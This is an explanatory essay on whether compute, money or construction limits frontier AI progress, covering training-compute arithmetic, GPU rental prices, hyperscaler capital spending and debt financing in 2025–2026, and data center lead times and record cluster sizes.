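# Compute Bottlenecks, Investment Limits and the Sources of Future Gains in Frontier AI

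## The argument and how to test it

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in the world when its developer releases it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models for weeks or months in what is called a training run, using thousands of specialized chips to adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until it does well on its training material. Since about 2012, developers have improved their models mainly by putting more computing power, or "compute", into each training run and by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. People disagree about how long compute can keep growing, and about how much models could improve through better software if that growth stopped.

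In 2023, a reader of LessWrong, a forum where AI is a major topic, briefly stated one position on this in a comment on Yafah Edelman's *Report on Frontier Model Training* (2023). The report is a long survey of what it takes to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, from chip prices to electricity. The forum's moderators featured it prominently, after some hesitation about publicizing knowledge that helps people build more powerful AI. Edelman now heads the data team at the research institute Epoch AI, according to her profile at MATS, a training program for AI researchers.

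The comment started from cost. AI supercomputers go out of date in about three years, the reader reasoned, so a developer must either earn the machine's price back by selling the use of its models or count the whole price as a cost of training. Four claims about the future followed:

1. The bottleneck for new frontier models will be building more powerful supercomputers.
2. More investment will not help much in solving that bottleneck.
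3. Most gains in capability will therefore come from more efficient software.
4. Open-source models will stay close to the frontier in capability.

Edelman answered that she could not tell whether the reader meant to attribute these claims to her, and added, "I do not endorse them." She gave no reasons. Her survey does describe physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of coordinating ever more chips and the possibility that a single supercomputer might need gigawatts of power within five years, but it was the reader who concluded from them that investment is futile.

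A shortage of supercomputers makes investment futile only if suppliers cannot respond to higher spending. Slower growth in compute would raise software's share of progress even if software advanced no faster. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, keep up only if those developers learn of new methods and have enough chips to use them. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes one mechanism that helps these models: better algorithms and hardware quickly lower the cost of training a model that matches the former state of the art.

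### Training runs and clusters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in a training run. For each piece of training material the model first makes a prediction, which engineers call the forward pass. An algorithm then works back through the model's layers to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) used a simple count: multiply-adds in one forward pass, times 2 (a multiplication and an addition are two operations), times 3 (one forward pass plus a backward pass worth two), times the number of examples the model sees. In a language model each parameter takes part in roughly one multiply-add per token, a token being a word or part of one. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is therefore about

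C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so C is roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) give the same quantity in other units and add that a standard laptop would need several millennia to do that much computation.

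Developers therefore use a cluster, or AI supercomputer, in which many AI chips are networked to work on one training run. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Using many chips speeds up training and provides enough memory for the largest models, which no longer fit on a single chip. Engineers divide the work in several ways at once. They can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own slice of the data, but all the groups must then exchange results to keep the copies identical. They can also place successive layers of the model on successive chips, or split one layer among several chips. According to Lohn and Musser, the developers of Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model, spread each copy over 280 GPUs by dividing the layers among 35 servers and splitting each layer across the eight GPUs inside a server.

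Splitting the work this way creates traffic between chips. Edelman compares the problem to tens of workers squeezing around a single item to fit their parts, and the crowding gets worse as the number of chips grows. For this reason, a developer cannot easily train one model on a hundred thousand GPUs in scattered data centers, though those GPUs can still answer customers' questions. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) write in *Pooling Europe's compute* that developers of the most advanced models "until recently" had to concentrate their compute at a single site, and they see distributed training as a way for Europe to avoid that requirement. The largest clusters now hold more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Large clusters can thus be scarce even when chips are not, and the 2023 comment is about a shortage of clusters.

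### Effective compute

Developers pay for bigger training runs because these have generally produced better models. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that within many existing fields of AI "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance". A larger model can capture more of the patterns in its data, but it needs more data to do so, and both the larger model and the additional data require more compute. The returns diminish as budgets grow. CSET's *Scaling AI* predicts that a model would solve about 65 percent of programming problems with a $10 million computing budget, 75 percent with $100 million, 80 percent with $1 billion and only 90 percent with $1 trillion. Actual records had already exceeded these figures when CSET published them, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

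That last point concerns software progress, which means getting more capability from the same hardware through better model designs and training methods, better-chosen data, and better ways of using a trained model. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. It captures improvements in training more fully than improvements in how models are used. In an early example from Lohn and Musser, developers in 2018 could match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, with one twenty-fifth of the original operations, a 25-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency on that task in six years.

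Researchers combine the two routes in one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × A,

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. A model trained in 2018 with AlexNet's original budget would have had 25 times AlexNet's effective compute, with no more chips.

The claim that most gains will come from software is ambiguous, because software's share can rise either when software improves faster or when compute grows more slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that C grows fourfold in a year and A threefold, so that E grows twelvefold. Because the factors multiply, their contributions are compared on a logarithmic scale, and software's share is log 3 ÷ log 12, or 44 percent. If a shortage of clusters cuts the growth of C to a factor of 1.5 while A still triples, software's share rises to 73 percent. The claim is then true, but E grows only 4.5-fold and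 software is improving no faster than before. Even the assumption that A still triples is generous, because researchers would have fewer chips on which to try new methods.

Training compute itself has two parts. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a summary of a longer series on forecasting, breaks effective compute down into the cost of compute, spending on compute and algorithmic progress. If S is spending and p the price of one operation, then C = S ÷ p, and

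E = (S ÷ p) × A.

In these terms the reader's second claim is about p. If investors raise S and p rises almost as fast, C barely moves.

### Prices and queues

An input is the binding constraint if more of it would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would not. One can tell whether money or physical supply binds by watching how the market responds when buyers have more money to spend. If supply binds, buyers bid against one another for the same machines, so prices rise, queues lengthen, and sellers can insist on longer contracts and bigger deposits. If money binds, capacity goes unsold and sellers cut their prices.

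Most real cases fall in between, because a higher price usually draws out some additional supply. If each 1 percent rise in the price p brings ε percent more chips to market, quantity is proportional to p^ε and total spending to p^(1+ε), so doubling spending multiplies quantity by 2^(ε/(1+ε)). The doubled budget buys no more chips if ε is zero, 15 percent more if ε is 0.25, and 74 percent more if ε is 4. "More investment won't help that much" describes the first two cases well but not the last. Supply responds more to price over longer periods, since a chip factory or power plant that can't be built in one year may well be running in five.

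The answer also depends on whose spending we mean. Suppose an industry has four companies that each spend $7.5 billion a year on chips, and chipmakers can deliver exactly one million chips this year, whatever the price.

| Case | Price per chip | Company A gets | Each rival gets | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company spends $7.5 billion | $30,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
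| Only A doubles its budget | $37,500 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All four double, this year | $60,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All four keep the doubled budget, year five | $30,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |

Company A doubled its budget and got 60 percent more chips, all of them at its rivals' expense. For the industry as a whole, this year's additional $30 billion bought no extra compute. By year five, the higher spending does buy more compute, provided that chipmakers have built more factories and their costs have not risen. Chip prices would stay high for longer if the bottleneck were something slower to expand than a factory.

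The real market shows the same split between companies. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that large technology firms secure chips and memory through long-term agreements, while smaller ones may pay more. Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave priority to about 1,000 of its biggest cloud customers and required anyone who wanted Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year. In Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, the chief executive of Arcee, a small AI developer, says a partner had committed capital and computing capacity, but Arcee lost the deal because the partner's data center was late.

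Results of the test have changed quickly. In September 2025 customers could rent a machine with Nvidia's H100, long the standard chip for AI, for 88 percent less than in January 2024, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. The figure came from Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud capacity and expected chip prices to fall sharply over the following quarters. But the price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, Exame reported from data by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that half the providers the firm had asked for as few as 64 GPUs of the H100's generation had none left, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. By October, one-year H100 contract prices had risen 60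 percent over twelve months, according to Hindustan Times.

Rental prices for older chips are better evidence of a compute shortage than those for newer ones. A GPU normally loses value as faster models arrive, so a falling rental price may reflect only the chip's age, while a rising price means something has outweighed that effect. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of 2026. Queues and contract terms are also consistent with a shortage. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20 percent late in 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. The same article quotes OpenAI's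 chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, on projects that the company was not pursuing "because we don't have enough compute".

Judging by these signs, supply was the binding constraint for most buyers in 2026. Two things weaken the inference from this to the reader's first claim. Rental prices reflect demand for chips for every purpose, and much of the new demand came from customers running AI agents, so a tight market does not prove that a frontier developer cannot assemble a large training cluster. Hoarding may also explain some of the scarcity. Exame cites a Cast AI finding that thousands of organizations left 95 percent of their reserved GPU capacity idle, because they had bought more than they needed for fear of losing access later. Cast AI has an interest in finding waste, and its sample is probably a poor guide to frontier developers, but idle capacity that someone has paid for does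 look like a supply limit to outsiders.

Sellers of computing capacity also show signs of a money limit. Ko, in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다*, an article for the Korean news service Newspim, reports a jump in CoreWeave's borrowing costs, along with a prediction from a rival, Nebius, that it would sell all the capacity it plans to open in 2027. Nebius has an interest in sounding confident, but the two reports are compatible. A cloud company that cannot borrow this year builds less, which later leaves its customers short of machines, so a limit on money can become a limit on hardware. The distinction between the two matters even more over longer periods. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates how large a training run would be feasible by the end of the decade, but leaves open whether developers would be willing to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars it would take.

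### Earlier versions of the argument

Doubts that compute could keep growing arose soon after its growth was measured. OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but saw room for several more years of growth because the hardware for the largest runs then cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Within two months, Carey replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the data, commonly read as a sign that extremely capable systems would come sooner, could easily support the opposite view.

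Lohn and Musser made the fullest version of the argument in 2022. They named three limits: the expense of training, the supply of chips, and congestion among processors in very large runs. They calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months at constant prices, training the largest model would cost more than the entire GDP of the United States by June 2026. Halving the price of compute every two years would delay that by less than a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at most and that progress would then depend more on efficiency. The reader of 2023 reached much the same conclusion, except that Lohn and Musser did not think software could make up for the lost growth in compute, since algorithms had improved 25-fold on AlexNet's task while compute grew 300,000-fold.

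They were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but growth continued at a slower and more durable pace in later datasets. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* reports a doubling about every six months, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports growth by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010.

Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, has since disputed the premise that developers lack larger machines. In his account, Microsoft and OpenAI built a massive new supercomputer for the successor to GPT-4, used its full capability, and got a model that "wasn't very good" and that OpenAI withdrew in July 2025. If so, access to a larger machine was not the binding constraint, because having one did not produce a better model. But one disappointing model is thin evidence on the returns to compute in general, and it concerns only one use of a cluster,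 training a single enormous model. Prices in 2026 suggest that AI companies want far more chips than they can get, whatever they plan to run on them.

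## What a frontier cluster costs and who can pay

### Two prices for GPT-4

The reader who wrote the 2023 comment had noticed a large gap between two prices for the same model. According to Edelman's survey, renting the chips for GPT-4's final training run would have cost about $60 million, yet she estimated that OpenAI had spent about half a billion dollars to create the model. She got the higher figure by counting the whole cluster. OpenAI probably used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at around $15,000 each. Edelman's best guess was that GPUs made up 70 percent of the hardware cost of such a machine, with networking equipment accounting for most of the rest:

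25,000 × $15,000 = $375 million

$375 million ÷ 0.7 ≈ $536 million

She considered any GPU share from 50 to 85 percent plausible, which would put the cluster's cost between $440 million and $750 million. A leaked budget supports this rough size, as it shows that OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4.

The two prices conflict less than they seem to. The final run probably lasted about 90 days, roughly a twelfth of the cluster's three-year working life. A twelfth of $536 million is about $45 million, and electricity, upkeep and the owner's profit could plausibly make up the other $15 million. The main difference between the prices is who pays for the remaining eleven-twelfths of the cluster's cost.

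Edelman charged them to the developer because of how companies rent chips. The $60 million is based on the low hourly rate that a customer gets by committing for several years. The payments continue long after the training run ends, so a developer with only $60 million could not have trained GPT-4. By the end of the contract the chips are close to obsolete, and the customer has in effect bought them. Edelman therefore thought such contracts were closer to mortgages than to rentals.

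Another reader objected that developers reuse their hardware. If OpenAI kept the chips for 18 months, using them for six months of experiments, three months of the final run and nine months of serving customers, training would account for only half of the $375 million, or $188 million. Edelman conceded that she was less sure of this choice than of any other in her method, but argued that the resale value of the chips depends on whether AI is profitable. If frontier models earn little, the chips lose value just when their owner most needs to sell them. A third reader, who had managed large cloud budgets, pointed out that customer traffic does not fill a cluster on the day training ends, so training always costs more than its proportional share of the purchase price.

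The commenter concluded that forecasters might be underestimating the investment behind a frontier model by a factor of six. Rent plus salaries came to about $100 million, and the cluster plus salaries to about $600 million. Without salaries, the ratio is about nine.

Someone must raise the full price of the cluster in advance, but that price overstates the model's final cost if the cluster goes on to serve paying customers or train other models. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted only the part of the hardware's value that each model's training used up. They found that this amortized cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 for the most compute-intensive models, and they expected the largest to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The amortized figure is the right one for judging whether a model was worth training, but a lender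 has to consider the whole cluster, because the developer needs it before any customer has paid for the model.

### The bill in 2026

Developers now order capacity by the gigawatt, the output of a large power station. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The upfront cost is about 70 times the price of GPT-4's cluster, though the comparison is loose because the $38 billion includes buildings and power equipment, and a site of that size does much more than train one model. Still, $38 billion is well above the earlier trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of the leading machines doubled every year, which would have raised it from $536 million in 2022 to less than $9 billion by 2026.

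OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so it is an ongoing expense. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's bill is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI (2026).

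Most of the machines belong to the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers. Their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, is the best public measure of investment in AI hardware, although some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), a Reuters analysis, puts the capex of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $556.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026, double the figure for the same months of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), using a slightly broader definition, gives $140.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Together, these figures imply that the five companies spent roughly $420 billion in 2025.

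The table below covers the four largest spenders. The quarterly figures are from company results, which Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* relayed from the Financial Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the companies' own spending plans. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, as of January ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($ billion) |
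|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 207 | −26 | about 630–660 | 720–740 |

The same four companies had spent $113 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Totals differ by a few billion dollars between sources, mainly because some analysts count finance leases, under which a company takes on an asset now and pays for it over several years. All four raised their spending plans between January and July.

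The developers' revenue has grown even faster than their spending on compute. In April 2026 Anthropic said its run-rate revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI had just reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* (2026), which reports both figures, notes that the two firms calculate revenue slightly differently. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that their combined run-rate revenue had reached $105 billion by August.

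That is a little more than the roughly $90 billion a year that the two companies were spending on compute, based on OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 and Anthropic's third-quarter pace. The comparison is crude because it sets a peak rate of sales against a full-year budget and leaves out salaries and every other cost. Even so, the financial position has improved a great deal since 2025. Epoch AI cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's own "optimistic" projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of more than twice its sales.

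### Operating cash flow

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers paid for data centers with money from their existing businesses, such as advertising, online retail and office software. This is the cheapest source of funding because it requires no loans or new shares. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated when this money would no longer cover the five companies' capital expenditure (capex). It fitted exponential trends to their operating cash flow and cash capex, using quarterly filings from the release of GPT-4 in spring 2023 onward. Cash flow was growing by about 23 percent a year and capex by about 70 percent. On those trends, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by about 38 percent a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38), and capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI described this as a simple extrapolation. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved the crossing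 about one quarter earlier or later, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by one quarter.

Capex overtook operating cash flow at about the time Epoch AI had projected. Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies generated $542.9 billion from operations and spent $556.9 billion on capex, a deficit of $14 billion. According to Murugaboopathy, capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) gives a deficit of $32 billion for the third quarter, which would mean the companies had a surplus of about $18 billion at midyear. CryptoPotato is a cryptocurrency site relaying research from the exchange Binance, so its figure should be treated with some caution, but it fits the company results. The four companies in the table had a combined deficit of $26 billion, which would leave about $6 billion for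 Oracle.

Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It expected free cash flow to turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year, but both had negative free cash flow by September 2026. Figures for a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet's included a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and the cost of stockpiling its own AI chips for sale, and Meta's was only $2 billion below zero. The five companies' free cash flow fell because their capex doubled over the nine months. Their operating cash flow grew by 29 percent, faster than Epoch AI's trend. If capex had grown by 70 percent instead, the companies would have had about $70 billion left over.

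The five companies cut their share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, and Alphabet and Meta stopped buying altogether. That saved $68 billion, but a company can make this saving only once. Some also have large reserves. Meta still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Oracle is the exception among the five, according to The Decoder.

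### Debt and new shares

A profitable company can spend more cash than it takes in for years if it can borrow the difference. All five companies were still profitable in 2026, partly because accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life, even though the company pays for it upfront. In the third quarter, Amazon generated $42.4 billion in cash from operations, spent $75.9 billion on capex, and raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt. Alphabet borrowed $29 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. By mid-October, companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds in 2026, around 90 percent more than in all of 2025, according to Binance figures reported by CryptoPotato.

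A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, but its existing owners end up with a smaller part of the business. Very profitable companies rarely need to do this, and the sums in 2026 were unusually large. By June the five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion in debt and equity together, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion from investors. In October Meta created a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, and within days it announced an offering of more than $95 billion ($97.5 billion according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026)). The chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom backed the offering, according to Financial Times figures reported by Finance.ua,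 so some of Meta's suppliers were helping it raise the money to pay them.

Reported capex leaves out much of what the companies have promised to pay. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capex plan for the year. It had another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and similar obligations. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns only a fifth of two large data center projects in Louisiana and Texas. It will put up the same share of the expected $41 billion cost and then lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors supply the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta's years of rent resemble the multi-year contracts that Edelman compared to mortgages.

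### Borrowing on a supplier's credit

A young AI developer lacks the decades of profits that an established advertising company can borrow against. Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, with about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings.

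The chips are TPUs, Google's alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. The lenders, led by funds of the investment firm Apollo, committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this transaction. That company buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

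Lenders still face the risk that Anthropic might stop paying, so Broadcom, which profits when customers deploy more TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it must then cover what the lenders it protects are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest group of protected lenders lent $24 billion at 5.75 percent interest, while another group lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee at 8.5 percent. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI points out that this overstates the value of the guarantee, because the protected lenders also get repaid first.

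The buildings are financed in a similar way. Developers at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Fluidstack, a cloud company that leases it on to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders at the Lake Mariner site still charged 7.75 percent on $3.2 billion, perhaps because they worried about construction delays or the limits of Google's promise.

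Epoch AI concluded from this case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The lenders agreed to most of the terms before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026, which makes the evidence stronger, and some of them took the risk on Anthropic without a guarantee. But the unguaranteed part was only 13 percent of the chip loan. The rest depended on the credit of larger companies, which can guarantee only a limited amount. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. If Broadcom accepted $29 billion of risk for every gigawatt or so, its exposure could approach $580 billion, less whatever the developers had repaid by then. A slump in AI would cut Broadcom's sales while making defaults more likely and lowering the price of used racks.

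### The case that money will run out

Investors had begun to worry about an AI bubble, in which cheap financing lets companies build far more than customers will ever pay for. The worry showed up in share prices late in October 2026, when Alphabet lost 12.6 percent of its value in a day, its worst fall ever, and Amazon and Meta also dropped after their results. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that Amazon's quarterly capex was about $20 billion above analysts' estimates. Phillips argued that the boom depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets", and that skepticism among shareholders therefore matters even when a company has plenty of cash. The price falls are only partial evidence of a funding problem, because Alphabet's advertising revenue had also disappointed and Amazon had forecast weak holiday sales.

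Analysts expected the five companies' annual capex to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their operating cash flow to rise by only roughly $340 billion, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026). The rating agency S&P expects a slightly different group, which adds SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai. SpaceX alone planned to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026.

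The annual cost of a cluster depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. The 2023 comment assumed about three years. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. That equipment accounted for about 65 percent of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter, or up to $33 billion. That single quarter's purchases cost about $5.6 billion a year if spread over six years, and $11 billion a year if spread over three. If the shorter estimate is right, the hyperscalers are reporting profits that they will later have to write down. Rising rental prices for old chips in 2026 supported the longer estimate, but those prices would fall if demand fell.

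The most serious difficulty is how fast spending is growing relative to the economy. Epoch AI estimates that AI capex worldwide is close to $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 percent of world output. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of GDP by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the four largest hyperscalers spent $730 billion in 2026 and kept increasing capex by 70 percent a year, they would spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $6.1 trillion in 2030, about 5 percent of current annual world output. Investors might pay for that if AI had made the world economy much larger by then. Without such growth, a lack of money would limit the industry within a few years, however many chips factories could make.

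### The reply from revenue

People who expect investment to continue point to sales. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in 2026 by August. Cloud revenue growth is also accelerating, and in the third quarter it reached 39 percent at Amazon's cloud division, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud. Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73 percent more than a year before. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan," and said he expected his cloud division to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

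These figures overlap. When Anthropic pays a cloud company for chips, the payment appears in the cloud company's revenue, and the money may have come from Anthropic's customers or from its investors. Sales between AI companies are therefore weak evidence of whether the industry as a whole earns enough to cover its costs. Revenue from businesses and consumers outside the industry matters most. Anthropic said in April that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, which is some evidence of outside demand. Meta is harder to judge because it sells little computing capacity and most of its return on AI comes through better-targeted advertising. It told investors that its Muse model was still "very compute-intensive to run" and would become profitable after large improvements in efficiency.

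Slower sales growth would also hurt quickly. In August, the rough combined figures for OpenAI and Anthropic were $105 billion in revenue and $90 billion in compute. If revenue doubled over the next year while compute spending tripled, the two companies would take in $210 billion and owe $270 billion. They would have to raise the other $60 billion from investors, who would have reason to hesitate because growth had slowed. Doubling revenue in a year would be extraordinary for almost any other company of that size, but these spending plans assume even faster growth.

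For now, the argument from revenue is stronger. In 2026 Amazon and Alphabet raised all the debt and equity they needed, at a cost that did not make them change their plans, and lenders financed a developer whose revenue was a fraction of the cost of what it proposed to build. Smaller companies have more trouble raising money, as CoreWeave's rising borrowing costs show, and a newcomer without a backer like Broadcom or Google would pay 8.5 percent or more, if anyone would lend to it. The October fall in share prices may still make money scarcer for everyone, but none of the four largest spenders responded by announcing smaller plans for 2027, and Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend considerably more.

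Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its 2026 capex plan, from $175 billion to $170 billion. It spent $45 billion on capex in the quarter, less than the roughly $50 billion it had planned, because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. Its free cash flow for the quarter was $18.6 billion.

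## What it takes to build the machines

Microsoft's late deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 show that a company with plenty of cash can still be short of machines. A developer that wants a new cluster needs a building with power and cooling, and it needs chips to put inside. Different companies supply these, and they work at the same time. The lead time, from the decision to build until the cluster is in use, is therefore roughly

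lead time ≈ max(site, chips) + installation,

where max means the longer of the two waits. Suppose the site takes 20 months, the chips take 10 and installation takes 3. The developer waits 23 months. If it pays the chipmakers to deliver four months early, it still waits 23 months, but if it pays the builders to finish four months early, it waits only 19. Extra money shortens the wait only when it goes to whatever is holding the project up.

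### From empty land to first use

The table below covers the stages of building a cluster, from order to first use. Epoch AI estimates construction times from satellite images, permits and company statements. It also estimates the times for chip parts, assuming that the factory has room for the order. A buyer without a reserved place waits much longer.

| Step | Who supplies it | Time | What extra money does |
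|---|---|---|---|
| Land, permits, grid connection | Property developers, utilities, public authorities | Varies most from place to place | Buys sites that already have them |
| On-site power, if the grid is late | Makers of gas turbines and generators | Months if equipment is available | Outbids other buyers |
| Building and cooling | Construction and equipment firms | Under two years from empty land to first use, in the fastest large projects | Pays for more crews or an existing building |
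| Logic dies (the processors) | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production | Made about 16 weeks before the chip ships | Outbids makers of phones and PCs |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Needed at least 8 weeks before the chip ships | Little until new factories open |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC | About 8 weeks before the chip ships | Adds production lines within a year or two |
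| Racks, networking, installation | Server makers; network suppliers such as Nvidia and Broadcom | About 150 days after the roof is finished | Pays for more crews and faster delivery |

Epoch AI uses the 150 days as a default when it has no better information, and pushes the date back if a site still lacks cooling or power equipment. Companies also define "operational" differently. Some count from the day a site first draws power and others from the day the first chips work, so these timelines can easily be off by a few months.

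Land is easy to buy, but Epoch AI points out in its study of Anthropic's financing that sites are scarce if they must already have a large power connection, a finished agreement with the grid operator, permits, equipment and builders. Anthropic's new data centers are at five such sites, ranging from 168 to 430 megawatts. Anthropic could have all five built at once because several developers had already begun the slow work of preparing them. One company can avoid the wait this way as long as prepared sites are for sale, but the industry as a whole runs out of them and then has to wait for new ones.

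### The largest sites

Epoch AI measures the size of a data center in H100-equivalents. It adds up the rated speed of all the AI chips on the site and divides by the speed of one Nvidia H100, about 1,980 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. For most sites, it estimates the power supply from images and permits, then calculates how many chips that much power could run. The table shows each new record since August 2024, followed by the records that Epoch AI expected in June 2026.

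| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
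| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 (expected) | New Carlisle | Amazon | 820,000 |
| July 2026 (expected) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,100,000 |
| October 2027 (expected) | Goodnight | Google | 2,000,000 |
| November 2027 (expected) | Cedar Rapids | QTS (developer) | 3,500,000 |
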